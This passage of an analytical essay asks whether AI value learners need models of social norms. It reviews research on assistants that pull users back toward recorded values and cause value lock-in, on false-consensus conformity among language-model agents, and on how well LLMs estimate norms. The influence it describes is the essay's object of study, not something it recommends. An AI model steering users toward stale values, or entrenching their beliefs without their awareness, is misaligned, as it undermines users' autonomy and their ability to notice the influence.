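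The theory's clearest failure concerned equal rights for legal immigrants. Individualizing arguments strongly favor these rights, but support for them fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration caused new worries about its effects. The theory leaves this out because it assumes that only people's opinions change.

The evidence for the process itself is less complete. Experiments on whether particular arguments persuade liberals and conservatives have had mixed results. Jansson and Strimling gave 375 people arguments on nine issues in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (2025). Strimling and colleagues report that the results support the assumption that individualizing arguments are generally more persuasive. Other theories could also explain much of the trend, such as the theory that people care more about individual rights as their societies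 become richer. But Strimling and colleagues know of no other theory that predicts how fast opinion will change on each issue.

A value learner could use argument advantage as weak evidence about where opinion is heading. The studies define a society's norm as its average opinion, so argument advantage does not forecast norms in Bicchieri's sense, which depend partly on what people think others approve of. In Riyadh, for example, average opinion already favored letting women work outside the home, but husbands still expected their neighbors to object.

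### When an assistant remembers who you were

If people consult an AI system every day, it may also affect how their values change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values, learns from what the user does, and influences the user toward the recorded values.

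For example, the father in the office might have taken two weeks of leave after his first child was born. When the second is born, his assistant drafts a request for two weeks, schedules his meetings around it and reminds him how much he enjoyed getting back to work, even though what he wants may have been about to change.

The model represents a person's values as a point $V$ in a space with many dimensions. The assistant's record is another point, $M$, and a third point, $E$, represents the values that would serve the person best in present conditions. At each step, the person's values change for four reasons:

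$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \text{exploration} + w_s(\bar{V}_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t) + \alpha(M_t - V_t).$$

Exploration is a small random movement. The next term pulls the person toward the average of their neighbors, $\bar{V}$. The term with $w$ is learning from experience, and the last term is the assistant's pull, with strength $\alpha$. (The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", although it really measures the assistant's influence on its user.) The record follows the person at the assistant's learning rate, $\lambda$:

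$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t).$$

Suppose that conditions change steadily, so that $E$ moves at a constant speed $v$. If everybody moves together, each person already matches their neighbors and the social term is zero. Exploration averages out. Eventually the person and the record both move at speed $v$ as well, but some distance behind. The record moves at this speed only if $\lambda(V - M) = v$, so it trails the person by $v/\lambda$. The person moves at this speed only if learning outweighs the assistant's pull by $v$:

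$$w(E - V) - \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lambda} = v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E - V = \frac{v\,(1 + \alpha/\lambda)}{w}.$$

This is the same lag that Tomašev and colleagues derive, written slightly differently. With a speed of 0.01 and a personal learning rate of 0.05, it gives:

| Assistant's pull | Assistant's learning rate | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 40 |
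| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 40 |

An assistant with a pull of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1 makes the person's lag four times as long. An assistant that learns faster has a more recent record and delays the person less.

The user might not notice that the assistant is holding them back. The distance between the person and the record is $v/\lambda$, or 0.1 when the learning rate is 0.1, however strong the pull is. In the model, people decide whether to use the assistant by how well its record matches their present values. At the paper's default setting, people at a distance of 0.1 use it about 95 percent of the time, whether they are 20 steps behind or 80. The assistant seems to understand its user well partly because it has kept the user from changing, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap".

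In a simulation of 1,000 people and their assistants, with values in 60 dimensions, a stronger pull from the assistants left people further behind steady change and slowed their recovery from sudden changes. Recovery was especially slow when the pull was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1. In one run, people whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 soon recovered from a large shock, while those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 were still far from the new optimum and still relied heavily on their assistants when the run ended 120 steps later.

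The paper describes the second group as trapped, but its equations imply that the group would eventually catch up if conditions stopped changing. With the default learning rates, a person with no assistant closes half of the gap after a sudden change in about 14 steps. With an assistant, this takes about 25 steps at a pull of 0.1 and about 80 at a pull of 0.5. The model therefore supports a weaker claim about value lock-in, that assistants could delay change for a long time without stopping it.

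The delay gets worse if conditions themselves depend on people's values, as they do when voters influence laws or colleagues decide what is normal in an office. Suppose that institutions move toward the population's average values at a rate $\kappa$. The speed of change then falls from $v$ to

$$\frac{v}{1 + \dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

If $\kappa$ and $w$ are both 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, institutions change at half their original speed when there are no assistants, and at a fifth of it when assistants exert a pull of 0.3. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because people are slow to follow institutions and also hold them back.

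In the basic model, social influence doesn't affect how quickly the population's average moves when the same values are best for everyone, because any shift a neighbor causes in one person comes with an equal and opposite shift in the neighbor. Social influence matters more when groups live in different conditions. Suppose the best values are +1 for one group and −1 for another. With equal rates of learning and social influence, the groups end up at +⅓ and −⅓, which suits neither. An assistant can have a similar effect if its developers train it toward one fixed set of values. Suppose that set lies at zero, and the developers' values influence a record with a learning rate of 0.1 as strongly as the user does. A pull of 0.3 would then bring the groups to +0.25 and −0.25, even if they never met.

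### What the model assumes

The result about neighbors depends on treating social influence as averaging. In Granovetter's crowd, one more rioter can bring in everyone else, and in Mackie's account, families can change together once enough of them have made a pledge. The basic model can't produce such sudden shifts, because each neighbor exerts only a small pull, in proportion to how far apart their opinions are. It is therefore better suited to gradual changes in opinion than to norms that can suddenly collapse. An assistant could affect those norms even more. For example, there would be no riot in Granovetter's first crowd if the assistant's pull kept the one person with a threshold of 1 from joining.

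A more basic difficulty is that the model assumes each environment has a best set of values. It counts people as worse off the further they are from those values, so it treats any delay in reaching them as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are bad, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant might then protect people by holding them to their earlier values. The model can't distinguish such changes from good ones.

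This also limits their proposed remedy. They suggest that an assistant should reduce its pull and learn faster when its user is far from the best values for present conditions. This works well in their simulations as long as the assistant does both, but if it only reduces its pull, the old record remains and later draws the user back. A real assistant would also have to know which values suit the new conditions better than the user's own, which is at least as hard as value learning. The researchers say designers would have to rely on indirect signals. Learning faster alone doesn't require this knowledge, but they warn it could make the system unstable.

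They also did not fit the model to any observed society. They chose the rates themselves, so 80 steps could represent a month or a century. As evidence that assistants influence people, they cite experiments such as one in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent for at least two months. Such experiments show that AI systems can change people's minds, but this one moved people away from their earlier views, while assistants in the model pull people back toward them.

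### Learning from nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to base a model of moral change on historical records. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, laws and speeches. For each of nine centuries, they further trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 on that century's texts. The 18 models stand in for people of their century. They summarized each model's values in 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and views of the world.

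They use these models to set three tasks for methods of alignment:

- Follow. An AI system learns from each century's model in turn and has to match its values as they change.
- Predict. The system has to come close to the values of later centuries as well.
- Coevolve. The system's output becomes training data for the model that stands in for people, so the two influence each other. The researchers then compare the result with what happened in history.

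The last task comes closest to testing for value lock-in. A system that only copies present values can do well at following human values but may keep its simulated humans' values from changing. Qiu and colleagues therefore want AI systems to learn how moral progress happens and help continue it.

The approach uses evidence that Tomašev's model lacks, but the evidence has serious weaknesses. Most people in the thirteenth century couldn't write, so the texts mainly record the values of a small, privileged group. Llama 3 had also learned from modern text before the researchers gave it any medieval books, and its answers may reflect both. Finally, nine centuries provide only eight transitions to learn from.

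The prediction task also rewards a system for matching the values of later centuries, whether or not those values were morally better. This is reasonable for the abolition of slavery, but it would also have rewarded a system in 1850 for anticipating the racial theories of the following decades. Each model gives a whole century one set of values. It has no sanctions or disagreeing groups, so it can't show why a practice like footbinding lasts for centuries and then disappears within a few decades.

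### Looking for lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for signs that AI systems are already narrowing what people think. It defines lock-in as a population's entrenchment in confident false beliefs, a narrower idea than value lock-in because the beliefs must be false. In its mathematical model, this happens when people and an AI system learn from each other and people trust the system too much. Each side then treats its own opinion, repeated back by the other, as new evidence, much as Oldenburg and Tan's agents convinced one another of norms that nobody had. In the paper's simulations, diversity of opinion falls before lock-in is complete, so the fall could serve as a warning.

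The researchers tested this warning against WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and language models. They found that the variety of concepts fell when new versions of the model appeared, and concluded that this partly supports the hypothesis. The finding is weak evidence about values, because people may discuss fewer subjects once they have learned what the system is good at, and a new version may attract different users.

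To detect value lock-in directly, researchers would need to know how people's values would have changed without the AI system. Forecasts of opinion aren't yet accurate enough for this. Over three years, Strimling and colleagues' forecast of American opinion was typically off by 5.4 points, while opinions typically moved by 5.7. AI assistants could therefore slow such changes considerably before anyone noticed a departure from the forecast.

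An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could randomly give some people an assistant that keeps a long record of their choices and others one that regularly forgets them, then compare how the two groups' values change. To study norms, they would have to give everyone in an office or village the same kind of assistant, because whether a father takes longer parental leave depends partly on what his colleagues' assistants advised them to do.

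## Is a sociological model necessary?

Whether a value learner needs a model of the group depends on what the model is for. It would seem to need one if, for example, a father's choice of leave depends partly on what his colleagues' assistants tell them. The learner might use the model to predict behavior, to tell values from social pressure, to foresee how values will change, or to decide what an AI system ought to do. The case for needing a model rests on different premises for each purpose, so we can accept it for some and reject it for others.

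None of them requires designers to write the model by hand. A neural network trained on enough data might learn to represent who expects what of whom without anyone intending it, and it would then contain a sociological model. A learner works without a sociological model only if it has no such representation, or if the representation doesn't affect its conclusions.

### Predicting behavior

The argument from prediction has three premises:

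1. What people do depends partly on what they expect others to do and approve of.
2. These expectations can change while people's desires stay the same.
3. Without a model of the expectations, a learner can't predict how behavior will respond when they change.

In Riyadh, some husbands chose differently after hearing one number about other men's opinions, so it is hard to deny that expectations matter and can change independently. The argument for a sociological model depends mostly on what a learner can't predict without one, and that claim covers only changed circumstances. The learner that mistook the neighbors' disapproval for a taste for abstinence still predicted public dinners correctly. In Tan and Ong's story about the tray, a model without norms matched people's judgments as well as the full model did. While a group stays the same, its sanctions affect people as steadily as prices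 do, and a learner can allow for their effect without knowing the cause.

A learner therefore needs to model expectations if it must predict what people will do after they move, after a rule changes, or after it gives them advice. An assistant that many people consult will often have to make the last kind of prediction, because its advice changes what they expect of one another.

### Telling values from social pressure

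The argument here begins with a claim about what AI systems are for:

1. A system that serves people should act on what they value, and not on whatever their neighbors press them to do.
2. Values and pressure can produce the same behavior.
3. A learner can't separate them unless it assumes something about how the pressure works.

The argument that a sociological model is necessary depends on the learner needing some assumption about social pressure. Even a designer who has the learner simply ask people in private what they value is assuming that people face disapproval only when others hear their answers, and that they will believe a promise of secrecy. These are sociological assumptions, though each takes only a sentence to state. The argument therefore shows that some model of sanctions is necessary, but the model can be much simpler than a theory of where norms come from or how they spread.

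### Foreseeing how values will change

A learner might know exactly what everyone values today and still be unable to say what they will value in twenty years:

1. People change their values partly in response to one another.
2. The result depends on who influences whom, as well as on what each person values at the start.
3. A list of individual values doesn't contain that information.

The premise about who influences whom matters most. It is well supported for norms, since a tiny difference between Granovetter's two crowds determined whether one person or a hundred rioted, but it is less secure for values. In surveys that follow the same adults for years, attitudes mostly change little, so much of the change in a society's average opinion may come from younger people replacing older ones. A forecaster could predict that part from people's ages and present opinions, without modeling influence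 among adults, but would still need to know what the next generation will believe. That depends on whom they grow up with.

Even if a sociological model is necessary, it may not forecast well. Strimling and colleagues used a theory of how arguments spread to predict American opinion, and their predictions were only slightly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

### Deciding what a system ought to do

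Some people want sociology to help decide which attitudes an AI system should respect:

1. What a system ought to do depends on which of people's attitudes deserve weight.
2. An attitude deserves less weight if a person holds it only out of fear, or because of a mistake about what others think.
3. Identifying such attitudes requires a model of sanctions and of people's beliefs about one another.

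This argument depends on the moral claim that fear or error reduces an attitude's weight. No description of a society can establish that claim, as the argument about the naturalistic fallacy implies. Many people would accept it for a man who abstains only because his neighbors are watching. It is more doubtful for a woman who values modesty because her parents once punished her for immodesty. She may now hold the value for its own sake, and could reasonably object if an assistant gave it less weight because of how she acquired it.

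If we accept the moral claim, we can use sociology to identify the cases it applies to. Someone who rejects the claim may still need sociology to apply other principles, such as the duty not to endanger drivers who expect others to slow down. So a sociological model may be necessary to apply a moral principle, but it can't supply the principle.

### Status games and innate values

Many proposals for AI alignment would have a machine work out what people would value if they knew more and thought for longer. In 2021 Wei Dai argued that these proposals take moral philosophers as typical of everybody. Philosophers tend to suspect that they are confused about morality, and want to reason their way out of the confusion. Dai thinks that few other people do. He draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which holds that people display virtue to gain standing in their group, and that the group's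 moral rules feel to them like facts about the world. His argument is roughly this:

1. Most people get their moral beliefs by competing for status under their group's rules, and not by reflection.
2. Such people will use an AI system to do better in the competition, or to feel surer of what they already believe.
3. A system that learns and extrapolates their beliefs will therefore tend to entrench them.
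4. Some of these beliefs would do great harm, or waste enormous opportunities, if a powerful system acted on them.

Dai gave an example of how this could happen with a system that did everything its users asked. Users might ask it to make them more moral, partly meaning that they wanted fewer doubts. He concluded that solving some versions of the alignment problem might not be enough to prevent suffering or waste on an astronomical scale.

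The evidence that status explains most people's morality is mixed. Storr mentions Marie Stopes, a birth control campaigner and eugenicist whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium. Her case shows that an admired person can hold views that later generations find appalling, but not that she held them for status. Storr also cites a study in which only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations were anonymous, but living donors often give to a relative or friend, which is hard to do anonymously. The students who marked down a dissenting wine taster only when others could see the grades are better evidence, though they had nothing important at stake.

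Dai's argument also depends on people using AI systems to defend their beliefs, which doesn't follow from competition for status alone. In a group that admires people for changing their minds, the desire for status would encourage reflection. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, said in the discussion of Dai's argument that she thinks nearly everyone's morality follows something like a status game, and that moral philosophers just belong to a group that awards status differently. Dai agreed. If they are right, whether people reflect depends partly on what their group admires, so forecasting how their values would develop requires a model of the group.

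Kosoy disagreed with Dai about people's real values. In her view, these are largely genetic and fixed, and for most people they include some concern for the happiness of others, spread very unequally. She held that status competition and philosophical reflection only determine which values people pretend to have, and that a learner should look for the values that make a person seem most like a rational agent. When Dai asked why she believed this, she said she had not written up the theory and pointed to work on signaling, which explains behavior by what it communicates to others.

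Kosoy's theory presupposes a model of the group whenever the learner infers values from behavior that other people can see, because the learner has to recognize the displays before it can ignore them and serve the fixed values. Suppose that Anna gives $100 a year to charity in a town that publishes donors' names, and Ben gives $40 in a town that doesn't. If publication adds $70 to what someone like Anna gives, she would otherwise give $30, so Ben is the more generous of the two. The $70 depends on what Anna's neighbors notice and admire. In a town that admired thrift, publication might reduce what she gave.

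Kosoy could avoid the subtraction by counting the wish for status as one of Anna's innate values. It would then be rational for Anna to give more when her neighbors are watching. But a system that tried to help her win their admiration would have to know what they admire. If everyone had nearly the same innate values, researchers could find them by studying human biology instead of Anna's behavior, but Kosoy thinks people differ widely in how much they care about others.

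She has also suggested a way for a system with many users to limit the effect of what they want for one another. The users bargain over possible futures, and everyone dies if they fail to agree. Before they start, the system replaces each user's utility function $U_i$ with

$$\tilde{U}_i(x_i, y) = \max_{x_{-i}} U_i(x_i, x_{-i}, y).$$

Here $x_i$ is everything user $i$ experiences, $x_{-i}$ is everything the other users experience, and $y$ is whatever nobody observes directly. The new function treats other people's lives as if they were already just as user $i$ would like them. For example, suppose a neighbor gets 5 from his own evening and another 2 if the man with the wine abstains. The new function gives the neighbor 7 whether the man drinks or not, so the neighbor has no reason to bargain over the man's drinking. A second round of bargaining uses the original functions, with the result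 of the first round as the fallback. The neighbor could then get the man to abstain only by offering him something the man wanted more than the wine.

A system could follow this procedure without knowing whether the neighbor's objection was sincere, which reduces the need for a social model. But the procedure makes a moral choice in advance, because the first round would disregard a friend's concern for the man's health as completely as a stranger's wish to interfere. Dai also doubted that separate private utopias would suit people who spend so much of their lives competing with one another for status.

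### Whether psychology is the deeper explanation

A reductionist could accept everything said so far about norms and still deny that a learner needs a separate theory of groups. Steven Byrnes, who studies human social instincts as a possible starting point for designing safe AI, provides much of the material for this objection. He thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they especially absorb the habits of people they see as high-status.

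In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes calls the most important of these drives Approval Reward. When you are talking to Zoe and she is paying attention to you, you feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. The brain extends this reward to situations where Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes argues that people therefore pick up social norms, take pride in keeping them when nobody is watching, and shun or punish people who break them. He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever it follows a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want its owner to notice it following rules, but not to take pride in following them.

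This account of internalization is plausible, and the sociological theories mostly assume internalization without explaining it. The biology behind the account is much less certain. Byrnes traces the drive to a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, but describes those groups as hypothesized.

But even a correct theory of the drive would leave a lot unpredicted, as one of Byrnes's own examples shows. Some people take a well-paid job to give much of the salary to charity. He says outsiders used to assume they were lying and wanted the money or the prestige. The practice has become more common, which he attributes to the growth of a community that admires it. Human brains presumably didn't change in that time. To predict whether a particular graduate would take such a job, a learner would have to know whose approval she wanted and what those people approved of.

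A small calculation shows that this information can be missing even when the psychology is complete. Suppose that everyone in an office slightly prefers blunt speech, by 1 unit, and that each person also cares about approval. If a share $x$ of colleagues speak politely and approve of others who do, and the rest approve of bluntness, politeness brings a net approval worth $3(2x-1)$. A person will then speak politely when

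$$3(2x - 1) > 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad x > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If everyone in the office is already polite, or already blunt, they will all stay that way. Two offices whose workers have identical brains could therefore have opposite norms because they started differently.

A reductionist can rightly reply that a complete account of every worker, including their memories and beliefs about the others, would predict the norm in each office. But that account would include who works with whom and what they expect of one another, which is the content of a sociological model. Psychology may be deeper in that norms exist only because of what happens in people's heads, but a learner with a general theory of psychology and no knowledge of the office still can't predict how anyone there will speak.

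Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose a "society-first" theory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. It takes the patterns that people complete as given, while Byrnes asks why anyone would absorb them. Value learning doesn't require settling which theory is more fundamental, but it matters which one is right about motivation. If people only continue familiar patterns, a new pattern should be enough to change what they do, whereas if they want approval, they should resist a pattern that the people they admire would despise.

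In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes also accepts that people seek prestige but doubts that this explains as much of their behavior as Dai and others think. He notes that people can be guided by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though impressing a cartoon character brings no real advantage. He is less sure whether pride in how one would look to an imagined observer would last without some chance of getting caught. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed, but a person with unchecked power might eventually stop picturing this. This matters to a value learner because an internalized norm might not survive a move to a place where nobody enforces it.

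### What language models have already learned about norms

Another objection is that language models have been trained on so much text about human life that they have already learned its norms. If so, designers don't need to add a sociological model, and showing this would be nearly as useful as showing that no such model is necessary. But the objection wouldn't show that a sociological model is unnecessary, because a language model that had learned norms from text would contain one.

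*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the objection. The researchers combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. In a survey from January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked each language model five times to estimate the average rating of every scenario, and took the mean of its answers. They then compared how far each model's estimates and each participant's ratings typically were from the true averages.

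| Model | Average error (points) | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The participants could only answer in whole numbers. With the models' answers rounded too, each model still did better than at least 96 percent of the participants.

These results are impressive, but the models estimated the average rating, while the people rated the behavior themselves. The survey's typical standard error of 0.32, with 40 ratings per scenario, implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a person's rating would be about 1.6 points from the average on a typical scenario. Someone who knew the norm perfectly but reported a personal opinion could therefore seem much less accurate than GPT-4.5. Strimling and colleagues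 defend the comparison by arguing that an appropriateness rating is mostly a person's estimate of a shared standard.

A follow-up from the same research program, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, had 320 people estimate the norms too. The six models still did clearly better on average, and combinations of people and models did better than either alone. So the different tasks don't explain the models' whole advantage.

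The models' errors correlated with one another at between 0.29 and 0.60. For example, people gave reading in church about 6.4 points, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. The researchers suggest that the models interpreted this as ignoring the service to read a book, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies far too low, perhaps because mumbling usually sounds bad, although it is the considerate way to talk there. Because the models tend to be wrong in the same direction, averaging their estimates wouldn't remove these errors.

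Models are much worse at estimating differences between groups. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Within a typical society, the models were good at predicting which behaviors were more acceptable, with correlations of at least 0.83. But they underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. For a typical scenario, their estimates of which societies were more accepting correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33. The three models from 2026 were no better than GPT-5 at estimating the size of the differences, although their settings weren't the same.

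The correlations were much higher for kissing and flirting than for ordinary behavior such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues think this may be because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Prompting the models in local languages helped a little, but none of the four reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers closely resembled their own estimates for the United States.

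The survey is an imperfect standard because its participants were volunteers, about 70 percent of them students, and may not represent their societies. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar bias in a study of moral values, where models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

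An accurate national average would still leave out disagreement within the nation. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found less agreement among people judging situations in their own country than among people judging situations in other countries. People may know of one rule for a foreign country but several competing rules for their own. A model trained mostly on outsiders' descriptions of a place could make its norms seem more uniform than they are.

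Text also seems to be a weak guide to how norms change. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, in 26 societies where an earlier survey had asked about 120 of the same scenarios. The models got the direction of change right for 46 to 65 percent of the scenarios. Guessing that every behavior had become more acceptable would have been right for 56 percent, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. The task was easier than forecasting, because the changes had already happened and people had written about many of them.

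### Who enforces a norm, and who wants it

Even if a learner predicted approval perfectly, it would not have learned what people privately want. Suppose residents of two towns rate drinking in public 2 out of 9 on average. Everyone in one town dislikes it, while nobody in the other minds but each person thinks the neighbors do. If Strimling and colleagues are right that people report the shared standard when they rate a behavior, the learner can't tell the towns apart by their ratings. If people report their own opinions instead, the ratings in the second town could fail to reflect its norm.

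Models may be able to estimate people's beliefs about one another if asked for them separately. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports success with one such belief. Models can also act out a false consensus. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested language-model agents in 100 scenarios drawn from areas where people are known to misjudge one another, such as drinking on campus. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of the agents that privately dissented conformed in public. This is evidence about how AI agents behave, but it doesn't show that a model could tell which real communities have a false consensus.

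A rating also doesn't show who would do something about a breach. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used 450 descriptions of everyday violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear, to ask 871 Americans how close friends and relatives, acquaintances and strangers would respond, and how they should. The possible responses included gossip, confrontation, avoidance and doing nothing. Participants chose "do nothing" in 22 percent of answers about close friends and relatives, 38 percent for acquaintances and 60 percent for strangers. Confrontation fell from 35 percent for close friends and relatives to 12.5 percent for acquaintances and 8 percent for strangers.

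The six language models predicted more punishment than this. The open models in particular predicted far more gossip among acquaintances. When the researchers asked how people *should* respond, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation, while the participants still preferred restraint. The models' predictions were worst for strangers, who mostly do nothing. They also rarely predicted that relatives would feel shame or guilt about a violation, although the participants often did.

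The study compares the models with people's predictions and did not observe any real violations. Rai and colleagues point out that people may overestimate how often others would punish, in which case the models exaggerate an existing mistake. An assistant with this bias might warn the father of resentment that most of his colleagues would never express, and so help keep the two-week rule in force. Rai and colleagues worry that widespread use of such systems could make people believe their communities are more punitive than they are.

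A language model's knowledge of norms is therefore a useful starting point only for some purposes, such as warning a visitor to the United States about singing on a bus. It couldn't replace evidence about a particular office, or about what the men there would say if they trusted one another.

### Rival theories and cheaper methods

Designers who include a sociological model have to choose one, and a learner with the wrong model could do worse than a learner with none. Sociologists disagree about which is right. For example, theories based on coordination, cooperation, power and status predict different responses when a firm starts hiring replacements for fathers on leave.

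Designers can reduce this risk by treating the theories as hypotheses, much as Dewey's machine keeps a pool of utility functions. Suppose that on one theory, colleagues resent the extra work, and the two-week rule has a 20 percent chance of surviving once there are replacements. On another, fathers are competing to look devoted, and the chance is 90 percent. A learner equally confident in both predicts a 55 percent chance. If the rule survives, the learner's confidence in the second theory rises to 82 percent. This works only if one of the theories is roughly right, but learners that model individuals face the same difficulty, since Byrnes's account of the brain is contested and psychologists still dispute whether moral judgments depend on harm.

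A sociological model could also give a system an excuse to disregard what people tell it. An assistant that attributes a user's religious observance to pressure from her family could interpret her denial as more evidence of pressure. To prevent this, designers could require specific evidence before the system discounts a stated value, such as the user behaving differently when she is alone or saying in confidence that she would like to stop. General knowledge about families like hers should not be enough.

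Asking people may often be cheaper than modeling them. The anonymous questionnaire in Riyadh found a level of support for women's work that nobody could have inferred from how many wives had jobs. A random sample of 400 people is enough to estimate how common an opinion is to within about five percentage points, if they answer honestly. Asking what they think others believe takes only one more question. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the typical student was. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) reports that students' views of their peers differed from their own ratings and varied less.

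This is a good objection to building an elaborate theory of norms when a survey would do, but it doesn't make sociology unnecessary. A designer who thought only about individual desires would have no reason to include the second question, and its answers give the learner part of a model of the group. Many people also don't know what they would do if their neighbors' behavior changed, so the survey can't provide that information.

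Privacy removes the fear of disapproval but not every reason to mislead. Kosoy points out that when a system combines many people's values, each person can gain by misrepresenting their own. The fisherman who wants a larger quota might exaggerate how much his family depends on the catch, even on an anonymous form. She suggests giving each person an AI "lawyer" to represent them as well as possible. The aim is that people have no reason to lie to their lawyers and skilled negotiators have no advantage, though the lawyers could still mislead one another.

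Deliberation could help where people haven't thought much about an issue or don't know that others share their doubts. In the deliberative polls that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of people read balanced information, discuss it in moderated groups and question experts. They fill in a confidential questionnaire before and after. Confidentiality matters because, if Dai is right, some participants will use the discussion to display their virtue. But deliberation is much more expensive than a survey, and it changes only what the participants know about one another. If a man learns there that most husbands support women working, his neighbors at home still don't know it.
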